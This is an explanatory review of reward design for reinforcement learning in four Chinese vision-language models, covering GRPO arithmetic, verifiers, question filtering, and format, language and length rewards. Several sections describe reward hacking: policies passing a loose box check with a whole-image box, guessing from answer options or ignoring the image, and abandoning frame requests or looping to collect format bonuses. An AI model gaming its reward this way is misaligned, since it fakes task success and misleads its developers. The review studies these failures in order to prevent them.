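# Reward design in reinforcement learning for Chinese multimodal reasoning models: GLM-4.1V-Thinking, MiMo-VL, Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-VL

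## The four models and how training uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a program or a second model gives that response a numerical score called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, usually run this stage near the end of training, after the model has learned language and facts from ordinary data. During this stage the model sees no correct solutions and learns only from the reward, so it gets better at whatever the reward measures.

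In 2025 four Chinese developers applied reinforcement learning to vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text and reply in text. Each published a technical report explaining its reward design.

### The models

Kimi k1.5, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was the first of the four models, released in January 2025. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on text and images together, with a context of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The text problems include math, coding and general reasoning. For images, the team used charts, science questions with figures, photographs whose location the model had to guess, and computer-generated scenes that test spatial and geometric reasoning. It also turned text into images so that the model would answer a question the same way whether it read the text or a screenshot of it.

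ByteDance followed in May with Seed1.5-VL, which it offers through its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. The model combines a vision encoder of 532 million parameters with a language model that has 20 billion active parameters. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning covered science and math problems with images, grounding (locating a described object in an image), visual puzzles, a spot-the-differences game and open-ended requests. This stage took 60,000 GPU hours, under a twentieth of the 1.3 million used for pre-training. Training the reward model for the open-ended requests took another 24,000 GPU hours.

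Xiaomi released MiMo-VL-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, in June. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for several purposes, including visual and text-only reasoning, grounding, counting, finding events in video and matching human preferences. Xiaomi published the weights from before and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders can measure what it changed.

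Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which has nine billion parameters, in July. The GLM-V Team's *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) covers both this model and the larger GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. Their reinforcement learning covered the widest range of tasks of the models compared here: science problems, grounding, reading text in images, charts and long documents, video, logical reasoning, instruction following, and agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI). The weights of both models and the code of the reward system are public.

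Newer products have replaced all four models. Zhipu added visual understanding to its GLM-5.4 in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). ByteDance has moved on to the Seed2.0 series, whose biggest upgrade is in handling images, documents and video, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*. Seed1.5-VL solved two of the main questions on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. Moonshot's current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 63% on ZeroBench, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

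The models' scores are now more dated than their reports, which are still unusually open about rewards and give the formulas and thresholds. The GLM-V Team even published the curves of a failed run. Xiaomi has since gone further in one respect by sharing more than 7,000 reinforcement learning environments and its complete training infrastructure with its newer MiMo-V2.6, according to Clubic's *Oubliez Claude, Gemini et ChatGPT, Xiaomi présente un modèle d'IA*.

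### Policy, rollout and reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question, the image and everything written so far. A rollout is one complete response, including the chain of thought and final answer, produced by sampling one token after another until the model stops. Sampling is random, so the same question produces different rollouts, some right and some wrong, and the method depends on this variation.

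In the Kimi k1.5 paper, x is the problem, z the chain of thought, y the final answer and y* the known correct answer. The reward r(x, y, y*) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is not, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward over all problems. Since z is not an input to r, the chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

When a task has a known answer or a fixed rule, a verifier can score the responses. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. The reports use these terms slightly differently. Xiaomi's team reserves RLVR for rules, the GLM-V Team also includes judge models, and the Kimi Team calls its judge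 a "reward model".

Many requests, such as describing a photograph, have no single correct answer. For these, people compare responses and mark the better one, though Xiaomi uses another vision-language model to do this. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these preferences, so that it can score responses no person has seen. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhipu, Xiaomi and ByteDance all combine it with RLVR, while the objective for Kimi k1.5 covers only problems with a known correct answer.

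Both kinds of training need a policy that already succeeds sometimes, so developers begin with a cold start, which is supervised fine-tuning on long worked examples in the desired format. It is less clear how much the quality of this start matters. ByteDance Seed observed that a stronger cold start led to a stronger final model. It ran four rounds of training, each time adding correct responses from the latest trained model to the fine-tuning data for the next round. Zhipu's GLM-V Team doubled its cold-start training from 1,000 to 2,000 steps and gained about two points on average, but the gain disappeared after reinforcement learning. Both findings can be true because ByteDance improved the examples, while the GLM-V Team varied the length of training. The GLM-V Team also reports steadier runs after a cold start on clean data.

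The advantage of a rollout is how much better it did than expected. Training makes a rollout with a positive advantage more likely in future and one with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the policy from before this stage. The four developers chose different KL settings.

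### One update in numbers

Suppose a question shows a triangle and asks for one of its angles, which is 40 degrees. The policy generates eight rollouts. Two end in 40, so the verifier returns 1 for those two and 0 for the other six.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, judges each rollout against the others for the same question. In the form that Xiaomi's team gives, the advantage of rollout i is

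A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so a correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

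The training step adjusts the probability of each token. Every token in a correct rollout has a weight of +1.73, which raises its probability in that context, while every token in a wrong rollout has a weight of −0.58, which lowers it. GRPO doesn't measure how much each token contributed to the result, so if a correct rollout contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the mistake gets the same positive weight as the fix.

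Xiaomi's formula divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so long rollouts count more than short ones. The GLM-V Team compared averaging over all tokens with averaging within each rollout first. Mean reward was about the same, but training was more stable when each rollout counted equally.

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If only one rollout in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each of the seven failures would have received −0.38. If seven had been correct, each would have received +0.38 and the one failure −2.65.

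If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight are wrong. In both cases, the rewards give no reason to make one rollout more likely than another. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software has to guard against dividing by it. A KL penalty would still pull the policy toward its reference model, but that pull doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

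This wastes more computation as the policy improves. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the rollouts are independent, a group of eight is all correct with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In a pilot run by the GLM-V Team, the policy exceeded 90% accuracy on more than half of the questions after only 200 training steps, and generating rollouts already took up most of the training time. The team responded by generating extra rollouts. If a share u of the previous groups was all correct or all wrong, the next round generates 1/(1 − u) times as many rollouts, with a moving average to smooth the factor, and training keeps the groups closest to an even split between correct and wrong answers. At u = 0.6, that means 2.5 times as many rollouts.

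Rewards can also take values between 0 and 1. For example, the reward for a predicted box can be its IoU (intersection over union), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Under GRPO, four boxes with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four boxes with rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 get the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. A difference that is too small to matter, or is only noise in the scoring, can therefore change the policy as much as a meaningful one.

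### Four algorithms

The developers differ in what they compare a rollout with and in how long they keep using it. Zhipu uses GRPO, which usually takes several training steps on each batch of rollouts. After the first step, those rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, so the algorithm clips the change in each token's probability to a set range. Xiaomi takes a single step per batch and then samples new rollouts, so its variant is fully on-policy and doesn't need clipping. ByteDance uses a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage depends on how the outcome compares with the prediction. Moonshot uses a form of mirror descent. Each iteration takes the current policy as its reference and maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from it. The resulting update weights each rollout by its reward minus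 the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. In the triangle example, the weights would be +0.75 and −0.25.

A critic uses extra memory and computation, but it removes the need to sample a group of rollouts for each prompt. ByteDance Seed samples only one rollout for each prompt that goes to the reward model, and four or eight for each prompt that goes to a verifier. Plain GRPO could not learn from the single rollouts, because the reward of a lone rollout always equals its group's mean.

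The Kimi Team left out the critic partly to save computation and partly because a critic might keep the model from learning to recover from mistakes. Suppose a half-finished chain of thought has two possible next steps, one sound and one mistaken. A perfect critic would immediately rate the mistaken step lower. But a model that takes that step, notices the error and recovers has practiced a skill it will need on hard problems, and rewarding only the final answer lets it keep the habit. This argument is reasonable, though the team presents it as a hypothesis. ByteDance kept the critic in Seed1.5-VL, which scored 85.6 on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with images, against 74.9 for Kimi k1.5. The two models differ in too many other ways for the gap to show whether a critic helps.

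The evidence on reusing rollouts is better, because Xiaomi compared standard GRPO with an on-policy variant. Standard GRPO learned faster at first but leveled off at around 20,000 training samples, while the on-policy variant kept improving throughout the test. The tasks were text-only, so it is still unknown whether the same holds for grounding or video.

### Reward hacking, and what images add

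These algorithms optimize the reward and have no direct access to the task it is meant to measure. This allows reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. Suppose a developer scored grounding by checking whether the predicted box contains the object. A box around the whole picture would always pass, and a policy that samples enough boxes would eventually produce one, receive the reward and learn to produce more like it. The GLM-V Team reports that a weak verifier in one domain can cause a whole training run to fail.

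Text-only math is somewhat easier to reward reliably, because the answer is often a number or formula that a short program can compare with the reference. With images, the answer may instead be a box, the start and end time of an event in a video, the transcription of a page, or an action on a screenshot, such as a click at a certain spot, written as a function call. ByteDance's spot-the-differences game asks for both a description of the differences and boxes around them. Unlike an answer such as 40 degrees, many of these answers can be nearly right, so the developer has to decide how much reward a nearly right answer should get. The GLM-V Team lists reward rules for twelve domains, some of which use only code, some a judge model, and several a mixture.

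## Choosing questions that can be checked but not guessed

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes rewards lucky guesses. Suppose the triangle question came with four options, 30, 40, 50 and 60 degrees, and the policy could not work out the angle. If it guessed at random, it would pick 40 in about two of eight rollouts. The verifier would correctly return 1 for both, and each would get the same advantage as if the policy had solved the problem. Training would then make the reasoning before each lucky guess more likely, whether or not it was sound.

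These errors mostly cancel out over thousands of rollouts, adding only noise, if luck is unrelated to what the policy wrote. When a shortcut beats chance, the reward consistently favors it, so the errors don't cancel. Answer options make such shortcuts easy to find. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that the reasoning model Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw only the options.

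Reward design therefore starts with choosing questions whose answers a verifier can check and the policy is unlikely to reach without solving the problem. Many tasks are hard to check. A video caption, for example, is hard to mark right or wrong, but the start and end times a model gives for an event are easy to check, so the GLM-V Team looked for easily checked tasks in every domain. Proofs are also hard to check, because the question usually states the conclusion and a comparison of final answers would pass any argument that ends there.

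### What the four developers remove

| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Difficulty filter before training | Image-free filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Drops them, along with true/false and proof questions | Estimates the pass rate from 10 answers and removes most trivial questions | None described |
| Seed1.5-VL | Removes the options | Keeps questions with 1 to 12 correct answers out of 16 | Removes questions answerable from the text, or from the text and a caption |
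| MiMo-VL | Rewrites those with a numerical or symbolic answer | Removes questions that advanced models cannot solve, and those its own model passes more than 90% of the time | Removes questions answerable from the text |
| GLM-4.1V and GLM-4.5V | Turns them into fill-in-the-blank questions | Combines the pass rates of several models with human ratings | None described |

ByteDance began with over a million science and math problems with images. It dropped multi-part questions and questions whose answer was a complex phrase, because its verifier could not compare such answers reliably. Xiaomi's filters left 80,000 visual problems, mostly at school level, so it added harder text-only math problems (*MiMo-VL Technical Report*). Before the main run, Zhipu ran a small reinforcement learning experiment in each domain to confirm that the data was sound and that the model could still improve on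 it.

Developers have to remove the answer options from multiple-choice questions before measuring how difficult they are. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right about 25% of the time, which could be mistaken for the score of a model working on a suitably hard question. Over 16 samples, it would guess correctly at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, and the question would almost certainly pass ByteDance's filter.

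Removing options has a cost, however. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes no sense without them, and wrong options written by experts can expose a model's misconceptions. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue for keeping the options and improving them. They model the probability that flawed reasoning still ends in the right option as

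(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for other reasons, mainly because the wrong ones are easy to rule out. Suppose λ = 0.5 and s = 0.8. With four options the probability is 0.525, and with ten it is still 0.45. If there are four options but the wrong ones are tempting enough to lower s to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.225.

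The experiments trained models on text-only exam questions cut down to two options, then tested them on questions with ten. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% when the wrong option in training was the most tempting available and 39.9% when it was the least tempting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% and 49.4%. Picking the wrong option at random worked nearly as well as picking the most tempting one (46.7% for Qwen and 52.4% for Llama), and training on all ten options worked better than either (50.1% and 58.6%). These results support avoiding implausible options more strongly than they support training on two-option questions.

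### Testing whether an answer is guessable

Even without answer options, some answers are easy to guess. The answer to a counting question is usually a small whole number, and angles in school geometry problems are often 30, 45 or 60 degrees. *Kimi k1.5* therefore also tests general question-answering tasks by having a model answer each question without writing any reasoning. If the model is right within eight attempts, the team removes the question.

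If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the test removes a question when at least one of the eight attempts is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, this is about 90%. At p = 0.05 it is only 34%. A question has an even chance of removal when p is about 0.083.

So a question that a model can guess one time in twenty passes the filter about two times in three, and it can then harm training. In a group of eight rollouts that only guess, the chance of at least one correct answer is again 34%. If exactly one is correct, it gets a large advantage, as any rare success does.

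With 32 attempts, the removal rate at p = 0.05 would rise to 81%. But a correct answer may come from knowledge rather than a guess, so more attempts would also remove more sound questions that the model sometimes answers correctly right away. The Kimi Team found that eight attempts removed most of the easily guessed questions.

Real attempts are not fully independent either. A model that answers "3" to every counting question will give the same wrong answer eight times when the true count is 4, so the question stays in the data. If the policy later learns to answer "4" by default, it will be rewarded without counting anything.

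### Questions that need the image

Vision-language models can also earn rewards without using the image. A geometry problem may state every length in the text, and a question about a famous building may need only general knowledge. Xiaomi removes questions that a model can solve without the image. ByteDance also removes those that a model can solve from the text and a caption, since a model could earn the reward with only a short description of the image.

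This shortcut is common in public training data. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on ViRL39K, a collection of image-based questions for reinforcement learning. Without the images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on questions that had no answer options, and InternVL3-9B kept about half, so converting multiple-choice questions to fill-in-the-blank would not have been enough to remove the shortcut.

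Many benchmark questions can also be guessed without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 vision benchmarks. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. The researchers discarded 40.7% of all the questions because the models answered them correctly too often. Questions can be made harder to guess. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored below 10% without the image.

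The highest estimates need some correction for lucky guesses. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 scored 48% without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But these questions had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting chance from both scores before dividing, as Ye and colleagues do, lowers the 63% to 45%. Asadi and colleagues also removed every MMMU-Pro question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed three quarters of the questions, but three models guessing at random would have removed 58%.

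In their study, GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. A filter that asks for a guess will therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the image, and neither Xiaomi nor ByteDance specifies its prompt. Filters also go out of date. MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, but newer models still answered nearly half of the remaining questions without the images, perhaps partly because the questions were in their training data.

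### What a model learns when it need not look

Ye and colleagues measured the effect on training directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, once with the real figures and once with a gray rectangle in place of every figure, and then tested both versions with real figures. Accuracy started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 points after training with real figures and by 12.5 points after training with gray rectangles. In a larger 7B model, training with gray rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with real figures. Learning to format answers doesn't explain this, because the share was about the same on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer.

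In one comparison in *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), blank images even led to a higher MathVista score than real ones, 65.4% against 61.9%. A developer who saw only the benchmark score would conclude that the model had learned to read figures. Visual skill can even decline while the benchmark score rises. In two longer runs by Ye and colleagues, which used real figures throughout, geometry accuracy rose to about 44%, while accuracy on a separate test of locating named points in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

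The same researchers then wrote questions that a model cannot answer without seeing the image. Each image shows labeled points on a grid, and the question asks, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Without the image, the seven-billion-parameter model was right 0.3% of the time. Training on these questions raised its accuracy on more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%, while training with gray rectangles in place of the images gave almost none of this gain. Adding a caption that answered the question reduced the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the images and the reward were unchanged. These results are good evidence for ByteDance's stricter filter.

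Questions chosen because they need the image may still contain useful hints in their text. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked every image in a set of physics problems that require them. Reinforcement learning on the masked set still improved accuracy on tests with images. They attribute the gain to hints left in the wording and regular patterns across the problems.

Developers can also build suitable questions from scratch. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates multi-step questions in which each step identifies the object needed for the next, and the last step yields a single number. A question enters the training set only if several people solve it independently and all get the same answer. Adding these questions to Alibaba's existing training data improved two Qwen models on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The average score over five benchmarks was 70.4 with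 full chains and 64.3 with single-step questions, so the gain did not come just from having more data.

### Matching difficulty to the policy

A question can be checkable, hard to guess and truly visual, and still teach nothing because the policy always or never solves it. If the policy is right with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both correct and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

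For groups of eight, this is 90% at p = 0.75, ByteDance's upper limit, but only 57% at p = 0.9, Xiaomi's.

The lower limit is harder to set. ByteDance drops every question that its model fails in all 16 attempts, partly because the reference answer may be wrong. (For prompts without a reference answer, it filters by the spread of reward model scores instead.) A question that the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so this rule also discards many sound but difficult questions. In *MMGist*, all 12 models failed 695 benchmark questions, and human reviewers found defects in 27.8% of those questions. Training collections may well contain more errors than benchmarks, but even so, many unsolved questions are probably just hard. Xiaomi uses stronger models to decide which questions are unsolvable, so it keeps questions that its own model might learn to answer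 later.

Pass rates measured before training soon become outdated. In Zhipu's pilot run, the policy mastered more than half of its questions within 200 steps. Moonshot and Zhipu both adjust their sampling as the policy improves, but they treat the hardest questions differently.

Moonshot combines a curriculum with prioritized sampling. The curriculum moves from easier problems to harder ones, because an early policy rarely solves the hard ones and learns little from them. Prioritized sampling tracks each problem's success rate s and draws problems in proportion to 1 − s. Three problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would make up about 7%, 33% and 60% of the draws.

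This rule focuses training on problems the policy often fails, but it gives the most weight to those the policy never solves, including any with a wrong reference answer. A problem with a 1% success rate gets almost twice the weight of one with a 50% rate, but only 8% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct one, compared with 99% for the easier problem. *Kimi k1.5* tests only the curriculum. Sampling all problems uniformly for 24 iterations and then only hard ones gave higher accuracy than uniform sampling throughout.

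Zhipu sorts questions into difficulty levels before training, updates the levels using new rollouts, and at each iteration shifts sampling away from the easiest and hardest questions toward the middle levels. The GLM-V Team calls this reinforcement learning with curriculum sampling and reports that it speeds up improvement, but gives no figures for the effect.

Some groups will still be all correct or all wrong. Zhipu compensates by oversampling at a ratio of 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of unusable groups in past rounds. Suppose a training step needs 500 mixed groups and 60% were unusable in the last round. The policy then answers 1,250 questions. If the unusable share stays at 60%, 500 groups remain. If it falls to 50%, 625 remain, and the software can drop the 125 with the most uneven split between correct and wrong answers. If it rises to 70%, only 375 remain, too few for the step.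 At a steady 90%, the policy would have to answer 5,000 questions to fill the same step, and only a better choice of questions would reduce that number.

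## Marking the final answer, and rewards for format, style and length

The software has to find the final answer in the policy's response before checking it. In a long response to the triangle question, the policy may mention 140, 50 and 40 degrees, reject one of them and return to it later. If the software picks out the wrong number, the reward will be wrong even if the comparison with the reference answer is accurate.

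### Finding the answer

Developers can have a language model read the response and pick out the answer, or require the policy to mark the answer so that a short program can find it. The first method lets the policy write naturally. The GLM-V Team found that it worked for simple academic questions, where the answer is usually a single number, and for tasks whose answers all take the same form. Across the team's full range of domains, however, the answers varied so much that the extracting model often made mistakes. Some responses also looped or ran so long that they were unlike anything the model had been trained to handle.

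Zhipu requires the policy to put special box tokens before and after the final answer, and the verifier compares only the text between them with the reference answer. During the cold start, the policy learns to write its reasoning in one part and its solution in another, with exactly one marked answer inside the solution.

Many other developers mark the final answer with \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around a formula. A program extracts the answer by finding the brace that closes the box. This is easy for \boxed{40}, and for a fraction the program only has to count nested braces. But the answer to a GUI task can be a complex function call. If the call types a closing brace into a code editor, for example, the program may mistake that brace for the end of the box and cut off the rest of the call. Zhipu's box tokens are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, so software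 can't confuse them with braces in the answer.

For short answers, \boxed{} still works well. The verifier in *ARS-VLM* (2026) reads the last box with balanced braces and gives zero to any response without a closed box. But in the tests, if there is no box, the software searches the final lines for phrases such as "The answer is".

Strict extraction during training can discourage sound reasoning because it treats a formatting slip as a wrong answer. Suppose four of eight rollouts find that the angle is 40 degrees, but only two of those four box it. Under GRPO, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the two correct but unboxed rollouts less likely. If all four had boxed the answer, each would have received +1.

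### Whether format should earn its own reward

The four developers disagree about whether to add a reward or penalty for format.

| Model | How the policy presents a checkable answer | Separate reward or penalty for format |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | No special marker described | None described |
| Seed1.5-VL | \boxed{} for science problems and puzzles, tags around the coordinates for grounding | Zero reward for breaking the think-then-answer template, and penalties for breaking a verifier's own format |
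| MiMo-VL | A fixed pattern of minutes and seconds for events in a video | None |
| GLM-4.1V and GLM-4.5V | Special tokens around a single answer | Minimal reward for using box tokens in an open-ended answer |

ByteDance removes the chain of thought before sending a response to the reward model, so it needs responses to follow the template, which marks where the thinking ends. A response that breaks the template gets zero, so following it is necessary to earn the reward but doesn't raise the score of a wrong answer. The additional penalties may work differently. If a wrong answer without a box scores lower than a wrong answer with one, the policy can increase its reward just by adding the box. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* doesn't give the size of these penalties.

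Xiaomi's team doesn't explain why it left out a format reward. *InftyThink+* (2026), which covers text-only reasoning, gives two reasons for omitting one in a system that builds each new prompt from the previous output. If the format breaks, the software can't continue and the rollout gets little or no reward, so a separate format reward would be largely redundant. It might also train the model to match a template instead of reasoning better. The redundancy argument applies to any verifier that can't read a badly formatted answer.

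Zhipu's rule against box tokens in open-ended answers addresses the opposite mistake, since a description of a photograph has no single final answer to mark. For checkable questions, the GLM-V Team acknowledges that a format reward can help the policy learn the right structure, but strongly recommends teaching the format fully during the cold start. In its experience, frequent format errors can destabilize training when the reward mixes format and correctness.

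The reason may be how GRPO computes advantages. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting a single answer between the right tags. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but six have the right format. Those six get a reward of 0.5 and the other two get 0, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. Training then makes the six wrong answers more likely because they have the right format.

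A smaller weight for format doesn't help in this case. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) weights format at 0.1 and accuracy at 0.9 because format is easier to learn. The six rollouts would then get 0.1 instead of 0.5, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages would be the same.

The weight on format does matter when some answers are correct. Take a group with two correct answers in the right format, three wrong answers in the right format and three wrong answers in the wrong format. With equal weights for correctness and format, the advantages are about +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12, so training still encourages wrong answers in the right format. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, the advantages are about +1.72, −0.45 and −0.70, so training discourages all the wrong answers.

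### Evidence on format rewards

None of the four reports includes a controlled comparison of training with and without a format reward. Several smaller studies do, mostly on vision-language models, and their results are mixed.

The format reward has little effect in some studies. In *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, removing the format reward barely changed the training curves. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL, could already use the required tags. In *MindCube* (2025), which tests spatial reasoning from a few views of a scene, accuracy was 50.8% with a reward for correct answers alone and 49.5% with an additional, smaller reward for format. A reward for format alone raised accuracy from 40.6% to 45.1%, even though it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Some of the improvement in studies like these may therefore come from answers that are easier to read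 rather than from better reasoning.

*TPRU* (2026) found that the format reward helped modestly. Its model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL, scored 1.1 to 4.7 points lower on five measures when trained without it. *Reason-RFT* (2025) used a more demanding format reward, which also required a caption and a summary. This clearly helped a model trained only by reinforcement learning, but made no significant difference for a model that had first learned from worked examples. That result fits the GLM-V Team's advice to teach the format in the cold start.

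Format rewards can also do harm when following the format is risky. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to study long videos by requesting more frames before answering. Each request had to follow a set syntax, and a mistake could lose the model its whole reward. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped making requests, because it could safely collect the format reward by answering immediately, even with a random guess. The researchers dropped the format reward, since an invalid request already ended the rollout and ruled out any reward for accuracy.

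They then tried a bonus for each kind of request, whether or not the final answer was correct. The model sometimes repeated the same simple request in a loop, and its reasoning collapsed into meaningless text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped this collapse.

A format penalty did more harm in a text-only experiment. *MEM1* (2025) trained agents on tasks that combined two questions. One version of the training ended the turn and deducted 1 from the reward whenever the agent used the wrong tags. That agent learned faster at first but ended with an exact-match score of 0.466, against 0.709 for the agent trained without the penalty. It also wrote less, and the researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged it from exploring better ways to reason.

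These experiments support making format a condition for the reward more strongly than they support rewarding it separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends the same after describing a model that collected format points while failing the problems. It suggests multiplying the format and correctness scores instead of adding them. Every reward in the group of eight wrong answers would then be zero, so none of those answers would get a positive advantage.

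Multiplication has a weakness, however. A policy that rarely produces the right format would almost never earn a reward, so it would have little to learn from. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) compromises with

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy counts only if the response closes its reasoning properly and has exactly one box in the answer. A correct answer in this format earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1. If the reasoning part is valid but the number of boxes is wrong, the response earns 0.05 whatever its answer. This gives a weak policy some guidance on format, but when a group has no correct answers, training can still reward wrong answers for being in the right format.

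### Mixed languages and repeated text

A correct answer earns the full correctness reward even if the reasoning switches between Chinese and English or repeats itself. Zhipu therefore gives a low reward to responses with extensive mixing of the two languages or large blocks of repeated text. The checks use both rules and models, and cover the chain of thought as well as the answer. The GLM-V Team publishes no thresholds, but the word "extensive" suggests that a few English technical terms in Chinese reasoning are acceptable.

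According to *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot's software detects repeated sequences during generation and stops the rollout early, which saves computation. It can also apply a penalty, but the paper doesn't give its size. ByteDance instead filters responses between training rounds, using hand-written text patterns to remove those with endless repetition or overthinking before it adds correct responses to the next round's fine-tuning data. This improves the next round's starting point, but it doesn't discourage repetition during the current round because the reward is unchanged.

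Tencent's newer Youtu-VL has separate rewards for both problems (*Youtu-VL*, 2026). One penalizes responses whose main language isn't the one requested, and the other penalizes excessive repetition of short word sequences, which can keep a model from ever finishing. The language rule is narrower than Zhipu's, because a response mostly in the right language could pass even if it contained many foreign phrases.

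### Moonshot's length reward

Repetition is only one reason that responses grow. The Kimi Team found that responses became much longer during reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose along with their length. But long responses make training and use more expensive, and people often don't like them. The team therefore added a length reward, which compares the rollouts for each question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

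A correct rollout gets a length reward of λ, and a wrong rollout gets λ or 0, whichever is lower. If all rollouts have the same length, the length reward is zero for all of them.

For three rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the length rewards are:

| Length in tokens | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moonshot multiplies this by an unpublished weight and adds the result to the correctness reward. With a weight of 0.2, the three rollouts would get 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 if correct, and 0, 0 and −0.1 if wrong. A short wrong answer never gets a bonus, and even the longest correct answer scores well above any wrong one.

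Early experiments showed that the length reward could slow the first phase of training, so Moonshot starts without it and then applies it at a constant weight for the rest of the run. Moonshot doesn't explain the slowdown, but the formula may cause it. If all three rollouts are wrong, the two shorter ones still score higher than the longest, so the policy learns to write less on a problem it can't yet solve. Early in training, when failures are more common, this could discourage the longer reasoning that the policy needs.

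The formula also doesn't account for how much the lengths differ. Correct rollouts of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 tokens would get the same +0.5, 0 and −0.5 as those in the table. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) adapts Moonshot's formula to shrink the length reward when the gap between the longest and shortest rollouts is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 tokens, for example, a gap of two tokens would reduce the reward to 0.2% of its normal size. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also leaves out the length reward for the first 480 training steps.

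This correction may be less effective than it looks, because MiniCPM-o 4.5 uses GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three rollouts are all correct and differ only in their length reward, this division undoes the shrinking. The advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, whether the gap is two tokens or 2,000. Moonshot's algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small length reward stays small.

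*HMPO* (2026) is stricter and multiplies the accuracy and length rewards. A correct answer earns a reward only if it fits within a length budget, which adapts during training. If it runs over, it gets zero, like a wrong answer. This pushes the policy more strongly toward short answers than Moonshot's formula does, but it can also give zero reward to the only correct solution to a hard problem because that solution is too long.

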